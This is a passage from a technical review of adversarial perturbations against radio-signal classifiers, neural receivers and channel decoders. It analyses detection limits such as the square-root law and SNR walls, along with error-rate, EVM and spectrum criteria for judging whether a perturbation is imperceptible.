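Here V is the total variation distance, half the total area between the probability curves for the two cases. It is hard to calculate for long recordings, so Bash and colleagues use the bound V ≤ √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. D is easier to use because it adds up over independent samples.

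For N complex samples, writing ρ for the PNR as a plain number, the divergence is

D = N [ln(1 + ρ) − ρ/(1 + ρ)].

At ρ = 0.1, the expression in brackets is 0.0044, so D is 0.563 for 128 samples. Any detector must then satisfy

α + β ≥ 1 − √(0.563/2) = 0.47.

A monitor that examines one burst of the running example will therefore make many mistakes, whatever test it uses. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it will miss at least 46% of the perturbed bursts, and the true figure is higher because the bound is loose. When the noise and the perturbation are both Gaussian, the energy detector is the best possible test, and the smallest sum of its false-alarm and miss rates, α + β, is about 0.59.

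The guarantee weakens quickly as the recording gets longer. Beyond about 450 samples, the bound falls below zero and rules nothing out. It also assumes that the monitor has only the perturbation's statistics. A monitor that has the actual waveform can detect the perturbation much better.

### The square-root law

The same calculation shows how weak a perturbation must be to stay hidden over a longer recording. When ρ is small, D is approximately Nρ²/2, so V is at most ρ√N/2. Keeping α + β above 1 − ε, where ε is the advantage over guessing that the monitor may have, therefore requires

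PNR ≤ 2ε/√N.

For ε = 0.1, the limit is −17.5 dB over one 128-sample burst, −27.5 dB over 100 bursts and −37.5 dB over 10,000.

Bash and colleagues derived this scaling for covert communication, in which a sender tries to transmit to a receiver without a third party, the warden, noticing. To stay hidden over n uses of the channel, the sender has to reduce power in proportion to 1/√n. At such low power, the number of bits per use is roughly proportional to the power, so the total number of bits is proportional to n/√n, or √n, which is known as the square-root law.

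If a sender tries to exceed this rate, then as n grows, either the warden is almost certain to detect the transmission or the receiver can't decode it reliably. Bash and colleagues proved that this holds even if the warden only measures average power and knows nothing about the code.

The law requires that the sender and receiver share a secret the warden lacks, and that the sender know a lower limit on the warden's noise. Bash and colleagues suggest the thermal noise of the best receiver available as a cautious choice for that limit. The same caution applies to perturbations, because a monitor may have less noise than the receiver under attack. If the monitor's noise is 10 dB lower and it receives the perturbation at the same strength, a PNR of −10 dB at the receiver becomes 0 dB at the monitor.

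Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, later proved the square-root law for a broader class of channels and calculated its exact constants. According to the survey *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019), the sender and receiver need no shared secret on some channels if the receiver's channel is better than the warden's. The survey also describes an exception to the law, in which the sender can keep up a constant rate by hiding data in the timing of items passing through a queue.

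An adversarial perturbation doesn't have to carry a message, so the number of bits is irrelevant, but the limit on power still applies. To stay hidden, the perturbation's total energy can grow only in proportion to √N, while a fixed PNR limit allows it to grow in proportion to N. No fixed limit, whether 0 dB or −30 dB, can therefore keep a continuous perturbation hidden from a monitor that knows the noise power and can observe for long enough.

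### When the noise power is uncertain

The best defence of the noise-level rule is that real monitors don't know the noise power exactly. A slightly high reading could come from a perturbation or from noise that is stronger than expected. Taking more samples makes the reading more precise, but it doesn't help distinguish between the two.

Tandra and Sahai (2008), in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, describe the resulting limit. Below a certain SNR, which they call the SNR wall, a detector can't work reliably no matter how long it observes the channel. To apply this to a perturbation, suppose the noise power may be anywhere between P_n/u and u·P_n. To be certain of a perturbation, the monitor needs even the lowest possible noise plus the perturbation to exceed the highest possible noise:

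P_n/u + P_δ > u·P_n, so PNR > u − 1/u.

An uncertainty of 1 dB in either direction means u = 1.26, which puts the wall at 0.46, or −3.3 dB.

| Uncertainty in the noise power | Weakest perturbation an energy detector can find |
|---|---|
| ±0.1 dB | −13.4 dB |
| ±0.5 dB | −6.4 dB |
| ±1 dB | −3.3 dB |
| ±2 dB | −0.2 dB |

With an uncertainty of 2 dB, the wall almost coincides with the rule's limit of 0 dB, so the rule is about right however long the recording is. With an uncertainty of 1 dB, the rule's limit is 3.3 dB too high, but the running example is still safely below the wall. An energy detector would need to know the noise power to within about 0.2 dB to find the example's perturbation in the raw samples.

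Filtering can change this result. If the perturbation has the shape of the transmitted pulse, its PNR after the matched filter is −1 dB, which is above the wall for an uncertainty of 1 dB. The monitor could then detect it from about 340 symbols, or 21 bursts, with 1% false alarms and 1% misses, even under the worst combination of noise powers.

A monitor can also reduce the uncertainty by measuring noise during silent gaps or in an empty neighbouring channel. If the perturbation starts partway through a recording, the monitor can compare the power before and after, as long as the noise stays steady. A claim that relies on noise uncertainty should therefore include the size of that uncertainty and the reason the monitor can't reduce it.

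### Does the perturbation look like noise?

A monitor can also ignore power and examine how the values are distributed. Bahramali and colleagues tested this approach with the discriminator described earlier, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 50 units. They used an autoencoder system that sends 4 bits in 7 complex samples, at a PSR of −6 dB.

A moderate requirement that the perturbation resemble noise lowered the F1 score from nearly 1 to 0.61, as reported earlier. A stricter requirement lowered the score to 0.53 and made the attack much weaker, but the attack still raised the block error rate significantly.

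Bahramali and colleagues take 0.5 as the F1 score for random guessing. But if half the examples are perturbations, a detector that flags everything scores 0.67, because it catches every perturbation and half of its alarms are correct. A score of 0.61 therefore doesn't show that the discriminator had learned anything useful.

Bahramali and colleagues gave the Gaussian reference the same mean and standard deviation, on average, as the perturbations. The two sets therefore had nearly equal power, and the discriminator could only tell them apart by other differences. A monitor in a real receiver would instead compare noise plus a perturbation with noise alone.

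That omission matters at this PSR. The experiments covered SNRs from 0 to 14 dB, so the PNR ranged from −6 to 8 dB. At the upper end, the perturbation was more than six times as strong as the noise. A monitor that decoded the message and subtracted the signal would measure about seven times the usual noise power, which would be noticeable within a single block of 7 samples. The low F1 scores show that the perturbations were distributed like noise, but the noise they resembled was stronger than the channel's.

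One advantage of a shape test is that it doesn't need an accurate figure for the noise power. A simple example uses kurtosis, which for complex samples is the average fourth power of the magnitude divided by the square of the average power. Gaussian noise has a kurtosis of 2 at any strength, so the energy detector's SNR wall doesn't apply.

Testing the kurtosis takes a much longer recording than testing the energy. If every sample of the perturbation has the same magnitude, as with FGSM, and the PNR is −10 dB, adding the perturbation to the noise lowers the kurtosis from 2 to only 1.992. Over N samples, the measured kurtosis varies by about 2/√N, so the monitor would need well over a million samples to keep false alarms and misses at 1%. An energy detector given the noise power needs about 2,400. The shape of the distribution is therefore a weak clue when the perturbation is weaker than the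 noise, at least for a test that ignores the order of the samples.

### Repeated perturbations

A perturbation that repeats is much easier to detect, because a monitor that knows its waveform can slide it along the recording and look for a match, as a matched filter does with a known pulse. In the running example, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, this method detects about 98% of perturbed bursts when it tests each burst on its own, even if the carrier phase is unknown. The energy detector detected 12% at the same PNR. If the monitor also has to try all 128 possible time shifts, it still detects about 80%.

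The monitor can estimate the perturbation's waveform by subtracting the known pilot from each received pilot signal and averaging what remains. Averaging reduces the noise but keeps whatever is the same each time. In the running example, 100 pilots leave an error with a tenth of the perturbation's power, and 10,000 leave a thousandth. This works only if the perturbation arrives with the same timing and phase each time, or if the monitor corrects for the differences.

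Bahramali and colleagues used 10,000 pilots to estimate a single perturbation that an attacker applied to every signal. When they subtracted the estimate, the modulation classifier was 67% accurate under attack, close to its 69% accuracy without an attack. When the attacker used a different perturbation for each signal, accuracy fell to 23% despite this defence.

Some sets of perturbations varied but were still so similar to one another that subtracting their average helped the receiver. The benefit disappeared only when the perturbations differed more. An evaluation that reports the PNR of a single perturbation should therefore also state how often that perturbation repeats.

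### Peak-to-average power

The ratio of a signal's peak power to its average power is another clue that doesn't depend on received strength, because attenuation reduces the peak and the average by the same factor. The ratio also varies between modulations. If a classifier labels a signal as one modulation but the signal's ratio fits another, the monitor has reason to look more closely.

*Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* tested this idea on BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16QAM signals of 1,024 samples each. FGSM with ε = 0.1 reduced the classifier's accuracy from 99.9% to 48%. For each modulation, Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller then compared the peak-to-average ratios of clean and perturbed signals with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the distributions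 are the same, so a small p-value suggests tampering.

| Modulation | Clean and perturbed, 50 signals each | Two clean sets, 50 signals each | Clean and perturbed, 200 signals each |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 0.00003 | 0.0044 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| QPSK | 0.0004 | 0.24 | 0.00006 |
| 8PSK | 0.00007 | 0.36 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 16QAM | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.014 |

With 50 signals, the test separated clean from perturbed signals for every modulation except 16QAM. With 200, it found a difference for 16QAM too, though with much less certainty. When Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller used all their signals, every p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰. They attribute the weak 16QAM result to the signals being too short. The amplitude of 16QAM varies from symbol to symbol even without a perturbation, so 1,024 samples, or roughly 100 symbols, are too few for a stable ratio.

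Comparing two clean sets is a useful check on the method because it should normally give a large p-value. For BPSK with 50 signals, it gave 0.0044, which an operator would take as evidence of tampering. With 200 signals it gave 0.99, so the earlier result may have been due to chance.

These p-values describe whole batches, so they don't give a detection rate for single signals. Fifty signals contain 51,200 samples, and every signal in a perturbed batch carried a perturbation. Detection would be harder for a monitor that receives an occasional perturbed signal among clean ones. The perturbation may also have been strong compared with the noise. If the signals had an average power of 1, an ε of 0.1 gives a PSR of −17 dB. At an SNR of 14 dB, the PNR would be −3 dB, and higher for cleaner signals.

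Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller also tested the probabilities that the classifier assigned to the four modulations. A well-trained classifier usually puts nearly all the probability on one modulation when the signal is clean, but it spread the probability more widely when the signal was perturbed. They measured this spread by entropy, which gave far smaller p-values than the peak-to-average test. With 50 signals, the p-value for 16QAM was about 0.000004 instead of 0.24.

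The peak-to-average test may still be more dependable in practice. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller expected it to work better on signals sent over the air, because a real channel can change a classifier's probabilities even without an attack. *The RFML Ecosystem* (2020) notes that the test suits only modulation classification but works with any model.

### A detector trained on perturbations

Zhang and colleagues (2025) built detection into the classifier. Their model is a transformer, a neural network that divides the signal into patches and learns how they relate. One output identifies the modulation, and a second labels the signal as clean or perturbed. They trained both outputs on clean and perturbed signals together, then tested the model on 1,000 clean and 1,000 perturbed signals from RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB.

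These conditions match the running example when the PNR is −10 dB. The perturbations came from PGD and from the fast gradient method (FGM), a single-step attack, here with an ℓ2 limit. Both attacks used full knowledge of the model and were designed to fool the detector as well as the classifier.

| PNR | PGD perturbations detected | FGM perturbations detected |
|---|---|---|
| −10 dB | 80% | 85% |
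| 0 dB | 68% | 89% |

Zhang and colleagues call all of these perturbations imperceptible under the noise-level rule, but their own detector found most of them from a single burst each.

Zhang and colleagues report overall accuracy and the share of missed attacks, but not the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean signals that the detector flags. Without it, their results can't be compared with the earlier calculations. For a Gaussian perturbation at a PNR of −10 dB, the false-alarm and miss rates must add up to at least 0.47, so a detector that misses 20% of attacks would flag at least 27% of clean signals. If the actual false-alarm rate was lower, either the perturbations differed from Gaussian noise in ways the model had learned, or the true PNR was higher than the dataset's SNR labels imply.

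Detection of PGD perturbations fell from 80% to 68% when their power increased tenfold, although stronger perturbations are usually expected to be easier to detect. The extra power probably gave PGD more room to fool the detector as well as the classifier. An energy detector would detect the stronger perturbations more easily, because a larger perturbation adds more power on average if it is uncorrelated with the noise.

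The choice of detector mattered at least as much as the PNR. Against PGD at 0 dB, Zhang and colleagues' model missed 32% of the perturbed signals, while four other models, including one with a separate detection stage, missed almost all of them. A researcher who tests only one learned detector may therefore call a perturbation undetectable when another detector or a simple power measurement would find it.

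## Testing whether the message still gets through

The tests in the previous section check for the perturbation itself. The intended receiver only has to recover the message, so a change that leaves the message intact may not matter to it. On this view, a perturbation is imperceptible if the receiver makes no more errors than it would on the clean signal at the same SNR. Flowers et al. and Hameed et al. both judge perturbations this way.

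This criterion measures something users of a link care about. But error rates also depend on the modulation, the error-correcting code and the SNR, so the same perturbation can be harmless on one link and ruin another.

### Bits, blocks and error vectors

The bit error rate (BER) is the share of bits that are wrong. Most systems group bits into blocks and add redundant bits with an error-correcting code, which lets a decoder repair some of the errors. The block error rate (BLER) is the share of blocks that still contain an error after decoding. One wrong bit spoils a block, so the BLER can be high when the BER is low. If errors are independent, 75% of uncoded 1,392-bit blocks will contain an error at a BER of 0.001.

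The Hamming (7,4) code, a simple error-correcting code, sends 7 bits for every 4 message bits, a code rate of 4/7, and can correct any single error among the 7. If the channel corrupts 1% of bits at random, the code fails on 0.2% of 7-bit groups, whereas 3.9% of uncoded 4-bit groups would contain an error. If the channel corrupts 10% of bits, the code fails on 15% of groups, compared with errors in 34% of uncoded groups, so it helps much less.

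An error-correcting code can correct almost all the errors caused by a weak perturbation, then fail quickly as the perturbation grows. A test should report the bit error rate (BER) both before and after decoding, because the BER before decoding shows how much of the code's capacity to correct errors the perturbation has used up.

Error vector magnitude (EVM) measures how far the symbols have moved, whether or not any bit has changed. If s_k are the ideal symbols and y_k the received ones after the matched filter, then

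EVM = √(Σ |y_k − s_k|² / Σ |s_k|²),

usually written as a percentage. According to iTecSpec's *6.8 Transmit Modulation*, a copy of an older mobile standard, the tester first adjusts frequency, phase, amplitude and timing to make the error as small as possible. EVM is therefore an aligned distance of the kind described earlier.

EVM changes smoothly, so it can show a loss of margin before the first bit error, but it does not measure the direction in which a symbol moves. A QPSK symbol that moves away from its neighbours adds as much to the EVM as one that moves the same distance towards them, although only the second is more likely to cause an error.

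Proving that an error rate has not risen takes a lot of data. If a test finds no errors in N independent bits, the BER is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. The running example carries 32 bits per burst, so it takes about 94 error-free bursts to show that the BER is below 0.001, and about 94,000 to show that it is below one in a million. Flowers and colleagues omit BERs below one in a million from some graphs because such rates are hard to measure. Saini and colleagues ran each test until they had counted 200 block errors or about 2 million blocks.

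With enough data, a test will detect some increase in errors from almost any perturbation. A claim that the message is unaffected should therefore include the largest increase allowed.

### How far a symbol can move

The spacing between constellation points gives a first estimate of how large a perturbation a modulation can tolerate. A receiver usually picks the constellation point nearest to each received symbol, so without noise an error occurs when the perturbation pushes a symbol more than halfway to a neighbour.

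In square QAM with M points, the I and Q values each take √M evenly spaced levels: ±a, ±3a and so on, up to ±(√M − 1)a. Neighbouring points are 2a apart, so the decision boundary is at a distance a. The mean square of the levels is a²(M − 1)/3. I and Q together give an average symbol energy of 2a²(M − 1)/3. Dividing a by the square root of this energy gives the distance to the boundary relative to the root-mean-square amplitude:

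a / rms = √(3 / (2(M − 1))).

If a perturbation moves every symbol by exactly this distance towards a neighbour, its EVM equals the ratio above. Its PSR equals the square of that ratio, provided the matched filter collects all of the perturbation's energy.

| Modulation | Distance to the boundary, relative to rms amplitude | PSR at which every symbol reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| QPSK (M = 4) | 70.7% | −3.0 dB |
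| 16QAM | 31.6% | −10.0 dB |
| 64QAM | 15.4% | −16.2 dB |
| 256QAM | 7.7% | −22.3 dB |

QPSK can tolerate about 85 times as much perturbation power as 256QAM. A single PSR limit for all modulations is therefore either too loose for the large constellations or needlessly strict for the small ones.

The running example has a PSR of −20 dB, so its EVM is at most 10%. The EVM reaches 10% only if the perturbation is shaped like the transmitted pulse. After the matched filter, a white perturbation gives an EVM of about 3.5%, and one outside the signal's band gives an EVM of almost zero.

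Even a perturbation of 10% of the signal's amplitude leaves the QPSK symbols far from the decision boundary, which is 70.7% of the amplitude away. The symbol SNR in the example is 19 dB, so the noise in each of I and Q has a standard deviation of 7.9% of the amplitude. If the perturbation pushes a symbol straight at a boundary, the noise must still move it the remaining 60.7%, or 7.7 standard deviations, to cause an error. That would happen about once in 10¹⁴ symbols. Raising the transmit power by 1.3 dB would restore the original margin.

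The perturbation in the example is imperceptible by the error-rate criterion. A receiver that records EVM could still detect it, because noise alone produces an EVM of 11.2% and the pulse-shaped perturbation raises this to 15.0%.

The table assumes that the perturbation spreads its energy evenly over the symbols, but an uneven spread can do more harm. If the example's perturbation put all its energy into one of the 16 symbols, it would move that symbol by 40% of the rms amplitude. A QPSK symbol would still be decoded correctly if there were no noise, and with the example's noise about one burst in 20,000 would have a bit error. A 16QAM symbol would cross its decision boundary. In a 64QAM burst, the same energy could push six symbols across their boundaries, while an even spread would push none across. The peak limit recommended earlier reduces this risk, but a test should still count errors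 instead of inferring them from an average.

### Transmitter limits in 5G

Real transmitters also move symbols away from their ideal positions, so mobile standards limit EVM. 3GPP, which writes these standards, sets the limits for 5G base stations in specification TS 38.104. ETSI's *5G; NR; Base Station (BS) radio transmission and reception* (2024) is the Release 18 edition. RF Essentials' *What is the required EVM for each 5G NR modulation order* lists the limits shown in the next table, and RF Wireless World's *5G NR EVM Measurement* gives the same figures for two types of base station.

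| Modulation | EVM limit | Equivalent PSR | Margin below the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPSK | 17.5% | −15.1 dB | 12.1 dB |
| 16QAM | 12.5% | −18.1 dB | 8.1 dB |
| 64QAM | 8% | −21.9 dB | 5.7 dB |
| 256QAM | 3.5% | −29.1 dB | 6.8 dB |

These limits are a better starting point for a budget than the decision boundaries, because they leave room for noise and other distortion. The running example, with an EVM of up to 10%, would meet the limits for QPSK and 16QAM but exceed the limit for 64QAM.

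The perturbation can't use the whole EVM limit, because the transmitter's hardware already uses part of it. Uncorrelated errors add as squares, so a 64QAM transmitter with an 8% limit and a hardware EVM of 6% has √(8² − 6²) = 5.3% left for the perturbation, which corresponds to a PSR of −25.5 dB.

Averaging can also hide a brief perturbation. In the 4G standard, which has the same four limits, the tester measures EVM over periods of 10 milliseconds, according to iTecSpec's *6.5 Transmitted signal quality*. If one burst in 100 carries a perturbation with an EVM of 10%, that perturbation contributes only 1% to the overall EVM.

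A perturbation that meets the limit is no larger than the distortion the standard permits, but it could still harm a neural network, since 3GPP set the limits for ordinary hardware faults rather than deliberately chosen errors. The limits also apply only to the transmitter, so they don't cover a perturbation from a separate device.

### The cost in SNR

Flowers and colleagues measured how perturbations added at the transmitter affect both the intended receiver and an eavesdropper's classifier. They generated 1,000 examples each of BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16QAM and perturbed them with FGSM. They then added noise and ran 10,000 trials at each SNR, assuming the receiver had perfect timing.

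They expressed the harm as the extra SNR the receiver needs to return to its original BER. This measure is practical because a transmitter can provide the extra SNR by raising its power.

For BPSK, a perturbation at an Es/Ej of 8 dB (a PSR of −8 dB) caused a loss of about 2 dB. It fooled the classifier nearly every time at high SNR, but an eavesdropper at an Es/N0 of 10 dB still identified 20% of the signals correctly. Lowering Es/Ej to 4 dB brought accuracy close to zero more generally, but increased the loss to about 4 dB. For QPSK, reducing the classifier's accuracy below 20% also caused a loss of 4 dB.

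The geometry predicts losses of this size. BPSK has points at ±1, so each point is one amplitude from the decision boundary. At a PSR of −8 dB, FGSM puts half its power into the Q values, which a BPSK receiver ignores. If the other half is spread evenly, it can move the I value by at most 28%, which reduces the margin by 2.9 dB. At −4 dB the same calculation gives 5.1 dB. The measured losses are slightly lower, as expected if the matched filter removes part of the perturbation and some symbols move in a harmless direction.

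At high SNR, a perturbation may degrade the link without causing errors. Above 15 dB, the stronger BPSK perturbation reduced the classifier's accuracy to about zero with no noticeable effect on the BER, because the link had enough margin to absorb the 4 dB loss. Someone who tests only at high SNR will therefore judge more perturbations imperceptible than someone who tests near the limit of the link's range.

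Larger constellations performed much worse. With 8PSK, an Es/Ej of 8 dB or less caused bit errors even without noise. This agrees with the geometry, because the 8PSK boundary lies at 38% of the amplitude, a PSR of −8.3 dB. With 16QAM and no noise, the BER was about 16% at 4 dB. At 0 dB it was about 25%, an average of one wrong bit per four-bit symbol.

The strong 16QAM perturbations also hid the modulation less effectively than noise did. At equal BER, the classifier was more accurate on the perturbed signals than on unperturbed signals in heavier noise. This comparison is useful for any perturbation meant to affect a classifier more than the receiver.

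### Limiting the error rate directly

Bounding a perturbation's norm limits the bit error rate (BER) only indirectly. Hameed and colleagues first tested a norm-bounded perturbation, then included the BER in the search for a perturbation. They used eight modulations at signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 20 dB, with a rate-2/3 convolutional code. The intruder's classifier took 128 complex samples as input.

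Their main budget was ‖δ‖₂ = 3. The block had an energy of 128, so the perturbation had 9/128 of the block's energy, or about 7% (a PSR of −11.5 dB). They chose this budget by experiment because it substantially reduced the classifier's accuracy without raising the BER too far.

The effect on the message again depended on the constellation. Against an intruder trained at 10 dB, BPSK and QPSK had no errors with perturbation norms of up to 6 (a PSR of −5.5 dB). For 8PSK, the BER curve shifted by up to about 5 dB. For 64QAM, the BER stayed high even at low noise. The main cause was the perturbation, since a PSR of −11.5 dB is almost 5 dB above the level that can push every 64QAM symbol to a decision boundary.

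Hameed and colleagues then tried two ways of protecting the message. One subtracts a penalty proportional to the BER from the quantity the search maximizes. The other allows only changes in directions that leave the estimated BER the same. At SNRs of 12 dB and above, both fooled the classifier about as well as the original method and caused far fewer errors when the penalty was large. For 64QAM, a large penalty brought the BER down to about the level caused by random noise of equal power, or below it, but the BER was still much higher than without a perturbation.

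Two perturbations with the same norm can harm the message by very different amounts. A paper that reports only the norm therefore leaves out this harm, which the norm was meant to control.

A stronger code, with a rate of 1/2 instead of 2/3, reduced the errors further but lowered the data rate by 25%. With this code, Hameed and colleagues found no errors for 64QAM at SNRs of 16 dB and above. The evidence is limited because they used only 400 blocks of 128 samples for these slow computations. For 64QAM that is about 19,000 message bits, so finding no errors rules out a BER above roughly 0.00016 but not one of 0.00001.

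The receiver's error rate also depends on how good the eavesdropper's classifier is. When Hameed and colleagues trained the classifier on signals from the whole SNR range, starting with the cleanest, it was much more robust to the original perturbations. Fooling it required larger perturbations, which raised the BER for 64QAM at the 2/3 rate. A low BER measured against a weak classifier may therefore underestimate the errors that fooling a better one would cause.

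DelVecchio and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks*, included error correction in the design of their attack. A neural network at the transmitter altered each signal and was trained to balance three losses: the classifier's confidence in the correct modulation, the harm to the message, and the perturbation's power relative to the signal's. They defined the harm as the BER after decoding multiplied by the EVM. The BER alone would not work because a count of wrong bits doesn't change smoothly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Multiplying it by the EVM provides a gradient that is weighted by the BER.

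DelVecchio and colleagues trained and tested the system at SNRs between 5 and 15 dB, with a receiver that had no information about the perturbation. For QPSK, including the Hamming (7,4) code in training lowered the SNR needed for a BER of 0.001 by roughly 1.5 to 2 dB. Some of this gain may come from ordinary error correction, since the comparison system appears to have sent uncoded signals. When both systems used the code, the one trained with it still did about 25% better, though they don't say in what unit.

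The classifier became slightly more accurate in exchange, but only over about half of the SNR range. Another test compared two systems with similar BERs, and the one trained with the code fooled the classifier more often. BER and classifier accuracy therefore have to be judged together, because a perturbation that does nothing can easily achieve a low BER. Giving more weight to the power cost did improve the BER, but it also made the classifier more accurate.

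An earlier version of the method kept the bit error rate down partly by moving the perturbation outside the signal's band, where a receiver's filter removes it but a spectrum analyser may show it.

*How to Make 5G Communications "Invisible"* uses a cooperative jammer to hide a transmission from an eavesdropper whose classifier takes 16 I/Q samples. To limit the jammer's power, the researchers set a target bit error rate (BER) for the receiver, plotted its BER against the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), and chose the highest PNR that met the target. For QPSK at an SNR of 3 dB and a target BER of 0.15, the limit was a PNR of −8 dB. At that limit, the eavesdropper mistook the signal for noise 65% of the time.

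This procedure is easy to follow and gives the power limit a clear purpose, but the target in the example is loose. Ideal QPSK with a symbol SNR of 3 dB has a BER of about 0.08 without any perturbation, so a target of 0.15 allows nearly twice as many errors. If the receiver decides each bit before decoding, no code with a rate above 0.39 can reliably correct a BER of 0.15, so a perturbation at this limit would be obvious to a receiver that uses a rate 1/2 code.

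A jammer placed closer to the eavesdropper and farther from the receiver needed less power to fool the eavesdropper and did less harm to the message. In a simulated 5G link with a code rate of about 0.8, the adversarial perturbation caused fewer bit errors than Gaussian noise with the same power limit.

In the simpler QPSK and 16QAM tests, the BER stopped rising at high power limits because the search often succeeded with less power than the limit allowed. Gaussian noise that always uses the full limit will do more harm because it is stronger. A fair comparison would match the measured powers of the perturbation and the noise.

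### When the receiver is the target

In the experiments above, bit errors are an unwanted side effect. When the attacked model is the receiver itself, they are the aim.

Saini and colleagues simulated a 5G link in which each block carries 1,392 message bits. At an Eb/N0 of 5 dB and a PSR of −10 dB, their strongest perturbations made about half of the Sionna NeuralReceiver's blocks fail. Gaussian noise had the same effect at a PSR of −1.5 dB, which is about seven times the power. For DeepRx, the corresponding PSRs were 1 to 3 dB higher.

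As calculated earlier, a PSR of −10 dB on this link is a PNR of about −5 dB, so the perturbation easily passes the noise-level rule. But a receiver losing every second block would notice within a few blocks. For a system meant to deliver data, the block errors matter more than passing that rule.

These figures come from a demanding test in which Saini and colleagues designed the perturbations for one set of radio channels and applied them to different channels. On the original channels, nearly every block failed at every power level they tested. They compared two versions of the attack. One measures the damage at each step of the error-correcting decoder, and the other measures it before the decoder, from the receiver's confidence in each bit. The table gives the BLER on the new channels.

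| Receiver | PSR | Damage measured inside the decoder | Damage measured before the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sionna NeuralReceiver | −12 dB | 0.00014 | 0.23 |
| Sionna NeuralReceiver | −4 dB | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| DeepRx | −12 dB | 0.000014 | 0.030 |
| DeepRx | −4 dB | 0.54 | 0.72 |

At −12 dB, the two versions differ by a factor of more than 1,000, although both were almost perfectly effective on the channels they were designed for. A test on those channels alone would have missed this difference. The BLER on unseen channels is a better guide to the practical threat because an attacker rarely knows the exact channel in advance.

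The more transferable perturbations put most of their power into the time slots that carry pilots, which a receiver uses to estimate the channel. Those slots stay in the same place when the channel changes. If pilots occupy two of the 14 time slots, concentrating the whole power budget there would raise the local PSR by 8.5 dB, from −10 to −1.5 dB. A PSR averaged over the whole grid can therefore hide a strong perturbation in the grid's most sensitive part.

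A conventional receiver also depends on pilots, but Saini and colleagues did not test one against these perturbations, so their results don't show how much of the weakness comes from the neural network. Two further tests would help separate the causes: applying the same perturbations to a conventional receiver, and adding Gaussian noise only to the pilot slots.

### When a weak attack looks like robustness

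Saini and colleagues first tried two standard attacks, a single-step one and PGD with 100 steps, and measured the damage at the decoder's final output. The receivers seemed robust. On unseen channels, neither attack did noticeably more harm than Gaussian noise of equal power. At a PSR of −8 dB or less, the BLER was the same as without an attack.

The fault was in the attacks, which both use the gradient, a measure of how the damage changes when each input value changes slightly. The decoder repeatedly combines its confidence values through a function that becomes almost flat when the bits are nearly certain, so the gradient almost vanished after several of the decoder's ten rounds. For the Sionna receiver, it was about 10⁻⁷ at the decoder's output, compared with 10⁻³ before the decoder. This left the search with almost no information about which changes would do harm.

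Researchers call this gradient masking. It is most severe on a good link, where the receiver assigns high confidence to its bits. A tester who stopped after the standard attacks could have approved a PSR limit of −8 dB for DeepRx. At that level, the better attack made 29% of blocks fail on unseen channels, about 10,000 times as many as Gaussian noise did.

The results pointed to the problem, since the 100-step attack did no better than the single-step one and neither did better than random noise. A low block error rate (BLER) under attack is good evidence of robustness only if the attack clearly outperforms random noise on a similar model and improves with extra steps. Testers should also search for a perturbation with an attack that bypasses the decoder, then measure the BLER with the decoder in place.

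Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026) studied the decoder on its own in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*. They tested two neural decoders, ECCT and CrossMPT, on short codes with BPSK and Gaussian noise. They counted frame errors, meaning codewords with at least one wrong bit, over a million test samples for each code.

For a code that turns 24 bits into 49, the CrossMPT decoder failed on one codeword in 50,000 at an Eb/N0 of 6 dB. PGD perturbations tailored to each received signal raised this to one in 26. A single perturbation reused for all signals raised it to one in 640, while random noise with the same limit raised it to one in 9,800.

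The size of these perturbations is uncertain. Lei and colleagues limit the perturbation δ to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 0.001‖y‖₂, where y is the received signal. This limit is a millionth of the signal's energy (−60 dB), but they describe it as a thousandth (−30 dB).

The result for random noise casts doubt on both figures. Adding independent Gaussian noise is equivalent to lowering the SNR. Noise at −30 dB would lower it by only about 0.02 dB, which should raise the frame error rate by less than 10%, but the reported rate rose fivefold. Judging by the decoder's results at 5 and 6 dB, an increase that large would take noise at about −16 dB. The tailored perturbations still do far more harm than random noise, but the power they need should be checked before anyone uses it as a power budget.

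Lei and colleagues also applied perturbations designed for ECCT to other decoders, using a code that turns 60 bits into 121. The table shows the average number of codewords per failure at 6 dB, so a smaller number means more frequent failures.

| Decoder | Clean signal | Tailored perturbation designed for ECCT |
|---|---|---|
| ECCT (neural) | 11,000 | 17 |
| CrossMPT (neural) | 17,000 | 55 |
| Min-sum (conventional) | 2,000 | 1,300 |
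| Sum-product (conventional) | 15,000 | 10,000 |

The perturbations transferred well between the neural decoders but did little harm to the conventional ones. On signals with only ordinary noise, CrossMPT was slightly better than sum-product decoding, but this gain was much smaller than its loss under attack.

This doesn't show that conventional decoders are robust, because Lei and colleagues designed no perturbations for them. A standard attack on sum-product decoding could fail because the decoder combines confidence values with the same kind of function that masked the gradient in Saini and colleagues' tests, so a direct attack would need careful design.

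## Testing the spectrum and the effect of filters

A perturbation outside the signal's band may cause no bit errors but still show up on a spectrum analyser. Its total power is summed over all frequencies, so it doesn't show where in the spectrum the perturbation lies. Two perturbations with a PSR of −20 dB can have such different spectra that a filter removes one and leaves the other untouched.

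### Where the power lies

The power spectral density of a signal is its power per unit of frequency. To estimate it, software cuts a recording into windows, takes the Fourier transform of each and averages the squared magnitudes. In a single window of noise, the standard deviation of the value at each frequency is as large as its mean, but averaging 100 windows reduces it to a tenth of the mean.

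Most receivers filter out noise and transmissions on neighbouring frequencies before they classify or decode a signal. Tests on raw stored samples may therefore count perturbation power that would never reach a classifier in a working receiver.

The PSR after the filter is therefore more informative than the PSR before it. Wen and colleagues call this ratio the narrowband PSR and define it as

in-band PSR = 10 log₁₀(P_H(δ) / P_H(x)),

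where P_H(δ) and P_H(x) are the powers of the perturbation and the clean signal after a filter H. The value depends on the filter, so a paper has to state its bandwidth.

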